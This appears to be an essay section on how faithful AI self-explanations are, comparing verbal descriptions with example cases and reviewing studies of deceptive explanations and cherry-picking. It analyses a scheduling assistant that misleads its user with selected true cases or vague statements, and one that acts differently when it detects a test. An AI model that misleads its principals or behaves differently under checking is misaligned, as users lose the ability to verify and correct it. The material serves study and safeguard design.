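Patient profiles have a handful of named features, so a model that explains its answer has few causes to choose from. Real prompts are longer and messier. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected harder cases with a system called CHIVE, which works in four steps:

1. Run a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
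2. Have a second model read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour that recurs.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measure how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. Have a judge score how well these experiments support the proposed cause.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, only 1 response in 30 contained the error. Gemma worked through the individual steps correctly and then went wrong in its summary, so the cause was the names `max` and `min` rather than weak arithmetic.

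A model's visible reasoning can also obscure the cause of its choice. When Qwen3-8B was asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time and reasoned that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list. When the agent moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs". They counted a claim as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also use a tool that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

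The score here is the chance that Opus rates a random true claim as likelier than a random false one, so 0.5 is guesswork.

| What the predictor could use | Score |
|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 0.814 |
| An activation oracle, which answers questions about activations in words | 0.810 |
| A natural-language autoencoder, which describes each activation in words | 0.808 |
| A sparse autoencoder, which lists active features with short labels | 0.812 |

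None of the tools helped, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with them. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely stated that one caused the other. For the natural-language autoencoder, a judge found an explicit causal statement for only 3 of 479 true claims.

A description can also make a wrong cause look likely. In one test, Gemma had to look up a streaming channel's goals and used the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting in a different tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

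These tools examine a model from outside, but Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models to explain their own behaviour, using the findings from tens of thousands of investigations. Before training, the models' explanations didn't help other models predict what edits would do. After training, the explanations helped weak predictors but worsened the predictions of strong ones, which could already judge well from the conversation. The trained models named specific causes with confidence and were often wrong.

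Narrower training, in which models learned to answer yes or no to "Would this edit change your behaviour?", worked better and brought them close to Opus 4.8's accuracy. However, a different model trained on the same data did equally well, so the improvement didn't depend on a model's private access to its own workings.

### Cases that a model makes up about itself

Giving an example doesn't avoid these problems, because a language model that writes "I would have accepted this at 3 p.m." is also making a claim about its own behavior. The search that Wachter and colleagues proposed tests each change on the model, but a language model can write a changed case without testing it.

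*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such cases are true by having ten open models classify a text, edit it slightly so that their own classification would change, and then classify the edited version. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used the same kind of self-consistency check and found that the results depend heavily on the model and the task.

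With a plain prompt, the smallest model (1 billion parameters) changed its own answer on 3% of film reviews, while the largest (72 billion) did so on 94%. Across all settings, each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the model first list the words behind its answer and then edit only those. The edits overlapped more with the words people had marked as evidence. The paper concludes that this made the counterfactuals less faithful to the model's behaviour, but the results are more mixed, since the success rate was higher than with the plain prompt in 11 of 20 settings. The three largest Qwen models did get worse on both tasks. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of edits that fell on human-marked evidence in film reviews rose from 43% to 60%, while its success rate fell from 92% to 82%.

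Rewriting a bad review as a good one is easy, so even a 94% success rate doesn't show that a model can identify where its answers change. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test, with tasks small enough to run the model on every possible input and find the smallest change that would alter its answer. When asked only for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that worked but was far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3, for example, gave the largest house in the data 46% of the time when asked how a house would have to differ for the model to predict a price above $1.5 million.

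When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models changed too little. On income predictions, the share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36% on average. No model found the smallest change in more than 32% of cases on any task.

Suppose the assistant accepts this kind of meeting from 10 a.m. onwards. If it says "I would have accepted it at 3 p.m.", that is true, but the user learns little about what counts as early. She would learn much more from "I would have accepted it at 9:15" if it were true. The assistant can find the real cutoff by running itself on times between 9 a.m., when it declines, and 3 p.m., when it accepts. If its answer changes only once in that range, five runs are enough to locate the change to within a quarter of an hour.

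Each run should take place in a fresh session, because seeing the earlier answer can bias the new one. The assistant may also need several runs each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different outputs and explanations for the same input, so a mismatch in one run doesn't prove an explanation false. But random variation explains only part of the problem. In the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, a predictor that knew two models' most likely answers would have achieved 78% and 91% of the possible improvement. The real predictors, given the models' explanations, achieved about 35% for each model.

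### Why the studies disagree

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the favourable ones because the tasks differ. A model judging a patient profile chooses among a few listed features, so its explanation will probably name one that matters. In CHIVE's conversations, any phrase could be the cause. The system also deliberately selects behaviour that a capable reader found surprising, so failures to explain it are little evidence about ordinary decisions. An assistant that scores meetings on three features is closer to the patient-profile task, while one that reads a whole inbox is closer to CHIVE's conversations.

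The results also depend on how the test questions are chosen. Chen and colleagues generate questions from the explanation and discard any whose answer can't be inferred from it, so leaving out guests doesn't lower an explanation's precision. The patient profiles vary features whether or not the explanation mentions them, so an explanation is penalised for what it omits. In the January study by Hong and Roth, explanations raised people's accuracy by 6 points on questions with added background facts and lowered it by 2 points on questions that GPT-3.5 had written.

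Studies also differ in what they compare the explanation with. Chen's 80% precision on yes/no questions would be unimpressive if readers could have reached 80% from the answer alone. Reporting a gain as a share of the possible improvement accounts for this starting point, but the same 8-point gain then counts as 20% when predictors start at 60% and as 80% when they start at 90%.

Finally, weak predictors benefit more from almost any hint. The stronger judge in Hong and Roth's January study gained half as much as the weaker one, and CHIVE's strongest predictors lost accuracy. A person checking her own assistant is a different kind of predictor, who knows her calendar well but can't read hundreds of transcripts. Of these studies, only Hong and Roth's January study compared people's predictions with and without explanations, and it found a gain of just 2 points. Evidence that explanations help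 models predict models is therefore only weak evidence that they would help her.

### One past answer or a whole objective

Nearly all of these experiments concern explanations of a single answer. To surface a candidate objective, the learner has to describe a rule that will also hold for next month's meetings. "I declined because it started at 9" could be the correct reason for one refusal but still leave out the rule's exception for short internal meetings.

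Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to testing descriptions of a whole objective. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each of 100 invented characters. One character, Macbeth, always chose between apartments, and his choices followed five random weights for attributes such as ceiling height. The training data did not include the weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices and estimated from these the weights the models were using. In separate sessions, the models reported how much weight they gave each attribute.

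The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, which hadn't seen the choices, produced correlations near zero, so common sense can't explain the result. Further training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75.

The scheduling assistant is in much the same position, since it too learns an objective from choices and then has to put it into words. The reports contain real information, but not enough to rely on. If both sets of weights followed a bell curve around zero, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that the report gets the direction of a weight right about 68% of the time, and 0.75 would raise that to 77%. Even after the extra training, the assistant would tell a user that it likes something it dislikes, or the reverse, for nearly one attribute in four.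 The test was also easier than real use, because the prompts listed the attributes, so a model could not leave out the one that mattered.

Evidence on models' general preferences is similarly mixed. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated their motivation for various tasks, then chose between pairs of them in separate sessions. When a model chose the same task twice, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other. But *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that both language models and people often behave differently from their stated preferences.

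Descriptions can also come from the structure of the preference model, which avoids relying on a model's account of itself. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a method that finds the dimensions on which people's choices differ, describes each one in ordinary language, and ties it to a direction in the model's internal representation. People can read and correct their inferred profiles, and the model uses the corrections in its predictions. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, using these dimensions improved predictions of choices the model had not seen, and people's edits improved them further.

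A label can still describe its direction inaccurately. If the direction labeled "early meetings" also responds to outside guests, the user will correct the wrong thing. To check for this before showing her anything, the assistant could give a second model only the sentence "I decline early meetings", have it predict the decisions on 20 varied invitations, and compare those predictions with its own decisions. If they differ on a short internal meeting at 9 a.m., the assistant should revise the sentence, and that meeting is also a good example to show her.

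## Which channel is harder to make misleading?

A second model can test the sentence "I decline early meetings" by using it to predict the assistant's decisions. But if the assistant picks the test invitations, it can pick ones for which the sentence happens to be right. It might do this deliberately if its training rewarded it for winning approval, or accidentally if most of the invitations in its files are of one kind, and the user would see the same perfect score in both cases.

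### Four ways to mislead

Suppose a user wants the assistant to decline only early meetings, but it also declines any meeting with outside guests. Four things could keep her from finding out.

| Way of misleading | Example | What she can check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | "I decline only early meetings" | What the assistant does with other meetings | One case, if she knows where to look |
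| Vague statement | "I decline disruptive meetings" | What "disruptive" means for particular meetings | One question for each doubtful kind |
| True but unrepresentative case | An early internal meeting that it declined | Meetings that the assistant didn't show her | Dozens of cases, if she picks them at random |
| List without the right answer | "Early meetings and ones with guests, or long meetings and ones with guests?" | Whether the list includes what she wants | A moment, if she thinks to look |

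Language models make false statements of this kind by accident. Karvonen and colleagues found that models confidently named the wrong causes of their own behaviour. But a false statement can at least be refuted. If the assistant says "I decline only early meetings" and then declines an afternoon meeting with a guest, its statement is wrong.

No decision can refute the vague statement, because "disruptive" may or may not cover guests. Vagueness doesn't lower the precision score that Chen and colleagues use, but a stricter tester would count a missing prediction as a failure.

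The unrepresentative case passes the most obvious check. If the user reruns the assistant on that early internal meeting, it declines again, as it said it would.

Falsehood is the only one of these problems that depends much on the channel. A case can't be false if a program has actually run the learner on it, although a language model can make up a case without running anything. The other problems can occur in both channels. A sentence can be true but unrepresentative, such as "I declined Monday's call because it started at 8". A case can be vague, such as an early meeting with guests, which fits several rules. Either channel can also leave out the right answer.

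### Why people read so much into a chosen example

An unrepresentative case does harm mainly because people often assume that whoever chose it had a reason, so they don't treat it as one case among many.

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this with Bayesian inference, in which a pupil favours the hypotheses that make the example most likely. Suppose someone points to a random object in a room and says whether it is a cat. Every object had the same chance of being picked, so the choice itself reveals nothing. If they pick at random from the cats alone, the choice favours narrow meanings of "cat", since a narrow meaning covers fewer objects and gives each of them a higher chance. A helpful teacher goes further and picks the example that will best lead the pupil to the right meaning:

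P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_pupil(h | d)^α

P_pupil(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

In these formulas, d is the example, h is a hypothesis, and P(h) is its probability before the pupil sees the example. The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours helpful examples. Each formula depends on the other, so the calculation starts with a pupil who assumes the teacher chooses examples at random, works out what a teacher would show that pupil, and then recalculates the pupil's inferences.

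Suppose the user thinks the assistant is equally likely to follow a broad rule, "decline early meetings", or a narrow one, "decline only meetings that are early, long and external". Of the eight kinds of meeting, the broad rule declines four and the narrow rule one. The assistant shows her one meeting it declined, which was early, long and external. Her conclusion depends on how she thinks it chose which meeting to show.

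| How she thinks the assistant chose | Probability she gives the narrow rule |
|---|---|
| At random from all eight kinds | 50% |
| At random from the kinds it declines | 80% |
| To help her work out the rule (α = 1) | 94% |
| To hide the rule from her (α = −1) | 62% |

The 80% comes from comparing the chance of showing this kind of meeting under the narrow rule, which is 1, with the chance under the broad rule, which is 1/4. A helpful assistant with the broad rule would foresee that mistake. It could show any of three other kinds of meeting, each of which would identify the broad rule at once, so it would choose this one only 0.2 / (0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1) ≈ 6% of the time. An assistant with the narrow rule can show only this kind, so the user gives the narrow rule a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.0625) ≈ 94%.

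If the assistant actually follows the broad rule, she is most confident of the wrong answer when she assumes it is trying to help, even though everything it showed her was true.

People do choose examples in roughly this way. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) point out that {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are both sets of even numbers, but a pupil who saw the first might think that "even" means "the number 2". They asked 60 people to move to one of three goals on a grid. Half were just earning points for reaching the goal, and half were showing a partner where it was. On trials where the choice of route could make the goal clearer, the people showing a partner took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the others.

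In a second experiment, another 60 people crossed a grid where stepping on some tile colours lost them points. Those who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those demonstrating it went out of their way to cross the safe colours, and some looped back and forth where two safe colours met. A viewer who knows that the demonstrator is teaching can learn from such a detour, because it would otherwise make no sense.

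Learners seem to rely on this too. Shafto and colleagues had participants act as both teachers and pupils, and their model fitted the results well for three kinds of concept. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz and colleagues (2011) found that teaching made children learn efficiently but also made them less likely to try things that seemed irrelevant, and so less likely to discover anything new. A user who takes the assistant's examples as a complete lesson may likewise stop looking for exceptions.

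An honest learner can also mislead by using a formula that people don't share to choose its examples. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 151 people to teach three bead patterns with a single ten-bead necklace. The study's Bayesian model ranks necklaces higher when they fit fewer wrong answers. For one set of patterns, it ranks a necklace that fits 13 wrong sets of patterns above one that fits 46. The teachers' choices resembled the model's, but the 295 people who then tried to work out the patterns did best with necklaces made by humans. The teachers may have expected pupils to read from left to right, which the basic model doesn't account for.

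### Misleading without lying

Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017), in *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, extend the Bayesian account by making α negative to model a sender who wants to conceal something. They first asked 96 students what they would say in awkward situations, such as coming home from Las Vegas after losing money. The students told a misleading truth ("I won $2000 playing Poker") 37% of the time, the full truth another 37% of the time, and an outright lie 10% of the time.

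The researchers then had people play a pirate who knows which of four treasure maps is genuine and must give an explorer a true hint. In the second experiment, with 76 people, pirates chose misleading hints far more often when the explorer thought the hint came from a teammate. When the explorer thought it came from an opponent, more pirates chose a hint that revealed nothing.

The explorer was imaginary, so the experiments show that senders expect selected truths to mislead a trusting person, but not how often they do. The 62% in the table above suggests that suspicion would help the user considerably, but a user who distrusts every example from her assistant also loses most of what an honest assistant could teach her.

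### How many cases it takes

Suspicion matters less if the assistant doesn't choose the cases. If a wrong objective departs from the right one in a fraction p of cases, then n random cases include at least one departure with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 5% and n = 20, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. To reach 95%, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, so the user needs 59 cases.

| Share of cases where the objective is wrong | Chance that 20 random cases reveal it | Random cases needed for a 95% chance |
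|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 14 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

These figures assume that she recognises every departure she sees and that the cases resemble the ones the assistant will handle later. If she catches only 70% of the departures, she needs 85 cases instead of 59.

If the assistant picks the cases, the formula no longer applies. It could pick every case from the 95% on which the two objectives agree, and she could look at 1,000 of them without seeing a departure. Even a random draw can mislead her unless she sees the whole sample. The assistant could draw 100 invitations at random, show her 20 of the about 95 harmless ones, and truthfully say that they came from a random draw.

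*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender whose model uses income, gender and years worked. The model turns down a woman's application, and the lender tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender left out that explanation even though it needs only one change and the lender had claimed to prefer explanations with the fewest changes.

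An auditor who knows the lender's stated preference can show that the lender did not follow it by finding one counterfactual that fits it better than the one the lender gave. To confirm that the lender did follow it, she would have to check every counterfactual the lender's methods could produce, which is rarely feasible. The lender could also look at the candidates first and then state whichever preference ranks its favourite highest.

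Hinns and colleagues tried this kind of concealment on a standard set of personal records. They secretly avoided counterfactuals that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status, and told an imaginary auditor that they preferred counterfactuals with the fewest changes. The concealment was detectable in none of the first ten records and in eight of the first 100. This fits the formula, which gives about a 43% chance that ten random records would contain no sign of a problem that appears in 8% of records.

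Standard quality scores were not much help. The explanations varied so much with the random settings that, in 25 of 100 paired comparisons, those from the restricted search changed fewer features on average than those from the unrestricted one, so an auditor relying on that score would have preferred the restricted search's explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) shows that, apart from selection, the results of several common methods for finding counterfactuals can also be manipulated.

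### Experiments on deceptive explanations

There is more direct evidence that false verbal explanations mislead people. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labeled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their answer. About half of them saw only the label, and the other half also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. Around half of the labels were wrong.

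| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations pushed people further towards the wrong answer, though the bare verdict had a larger effect. Deceptive explanations also changed ratings by 0.29 to 0.40 points more than honest ones. That comparison wasn't planned in advance, and the difference may arise partly because someone who already believes a true headline can't change their rating much when an honest explanation confirms it.

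In an earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) report that people believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation did not logically support the verdict. For true headlines, the difference was not significant. Scores on a test of reflective thinking made no significant difference. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. But they gave that rating after seeing the AI's feedback, so the explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable.

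Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, found a similar weakness with a newer model. They showed 205 people 40 exam questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation, and asked them to rate their trust in the answer on a seven-point scale. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. In about 65% of ratings, people said they had relied mainly on the explanation. In those cases they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 against 4.59). When they relied on what they already knew, their trust was 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. They were also more sceptical of wrong answers to easy questions, but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

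Both studies selected their explanations for quality, so they show how misleading a polished false explanation can be, not how often a typical explanation misleads. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), by contrast, people who read explanations did not follow wrong advice more often than people who saw none. These explanations quoted parts of the evidence and described how each part affected the verdict. Quoting the evidence may help readers spot inconsistencies, although according to the paper, cherry-picked evidence could still be highly persuasive.

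In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive an AI remains when it has to stick to the truth. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model. When a version of GPT-4o without safeguards argued for the theory and was free to lie, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. When the standard GPT-4o argued for the theory and was told to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.55 points.

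The instruction worked partly because the model argued against the theory, or didn't argue for it, in about 15% of the conversations. Belief still rose by about 5 points in the quarter of the conversations with the most accurate claims, even though nearly all of the theories were false, so a few lies don't explain the remaining effect. Requiring true statements therefore removed about two-thirds of the effect. Requiring real cases may have a similar limit, since it stops a learner from inventing evidence but not from selecting it.

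People recovered from the lies when a second AI conversation rebutted them after the first experiment. Their belief fell to almost 6 points below where it had started. This kind of rebuttal requires a false claim to correct, so the user who saw only harmless meetings would need to see the others instead.

All of these experiments concern facts about the world. None had an AI misdescribe its own objective, and none compared a misleading sentence with a misleading set of cases. The user knows best what she wants, which should protect her as prior knowledge protected Fan's participants. But a false description misleads her about what the assistant will do, which she doesn't already know. Unlike the people reading headlines, though, she can check the description by trying the assistant out.

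### What the safeguards can catch

The user can pick cases herself or draw them at random. She is good at testing what already worries her, such as Friday meetings, but she also needs random cases because she won't test for a mistake that hasn't occurred to her. Before seeing any results, she can choose a simple rule, such as every tenth invitation since March, and then look at every invitation it selects. Hinns and colleagues likewise recommend fixing the procedure in advance rather than trying to detect selection afterwards. Checking 59 invitations at ten seconds each would take her about ten minutes.

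A random sample of this size can easily miss rare mistakes. A rule that goes wrong in 1% of cases will probably make no mistakes in her 59 sampled meetings, so she should add the few meetings where a wrong decision would harm her most.

**Running the assistant on what its description predicts** catches false statements, and also vague ones if a missing prediction counts as a failure. It takes computer time but very little of her own. Suppose a second model reads only the description and correctly predicts the assistant's decisions on about 3,000 random invitations, more than she could ever judge herself. She can then be 95% confident that the description is wrong in no more than 0.1% of such cases.

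The second model might interpret "early" differently than she does, so she should see a few of its predictions near the boundary. This test also doesn't show whether the rule is the one she wants, because an accurate description of the wrong objective would pass.

**A "none of these" option** is the easiest fix for an incomplete list, but it works only if she notices that something is missing. It also has to be separate from the candidates' answers, unlike "none of the above" in the question about Alice's photo. Even then, it doesn't help with the other three problems, because someone convinced by a false description has no reason to press it.

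A second party, such as a colleague or another AI, can choose cases likely to contradict the description instead of sampling at random. Given "I decline only early meetings", the checker might guess that guests also matter and try an afternoon meeting with a guest. One contrary case is enough to refute the description, and the checker may find a mistake that affects one meeting in 10,000, which random sampling would almost certainly miss.

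A search that finds no mistakes is hard to interpret, though, because the searcher may have looked in the wrong places. Fifty-nine random cases without a mistake, by contrast, put a limit on how common a mistake is likely to be. A second AI with similar training might overlook the same things as the first, and if it also gains from the user's approval, it has a reason to stop searching early.

All four safeguards assume that the assistant treats a test like ordinary use. If it can tell that someone is checking, it could decline only early meetings until the test ends, and both its description and its cases would look correct. The tester should therefore present invitations exactly as they would arrive in the calendar.

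### The case for examples and the case for words

The main advantage of examples is that a real run accurately shows what the learner did. A deceiver who has to show true cases may also reveal some of the truth. In the first pirate experiment, 120 students chose the misleading hint less often when it ruled out more of the false maps.

However, some of the misleading hints ruled out no maps at all while still seeming to point to the wrong one. The early, long, external meeting is the same kind of hint, because it is declined under both the broad and narrow rules. Examples are therefore reliably harder to make misleading only when someone other than the learner chooses them.

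Words are arguably harder to make misleading, because a general statement also applies to cases the learner hasn't shown. "I decline only early meetings" covers every invitation the user will ever receive, so a single exception disproves it. A learner that shows only cases, even 20 true ones, never has to commit to a claim about the next one. This argument fails if the statement is vague or if nobody tests it. Participants in Danry's and Fan's experiments had only the words to go on, and they often believed false statements.

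If a computer has already checked a description on thousands of cases, whether it works better than random examples depends on how well people recognise a wrong rule when they read it. Suppose the assistant's objective is wrong in 1% of cases and the user has ten minutes, enough to check 59 random invitations. Those invitations have a 45% chance of including a mistake. If the description states the part of the rule that is wrong, reading it is better as long as she has more than a 45% chance of noticing that it isn't what she wants. For an objective that is wrong in 5% of cases, she would need more than a 95% chance of noticing. The teaching games and the studies of reward explanations didn't measure that chance.
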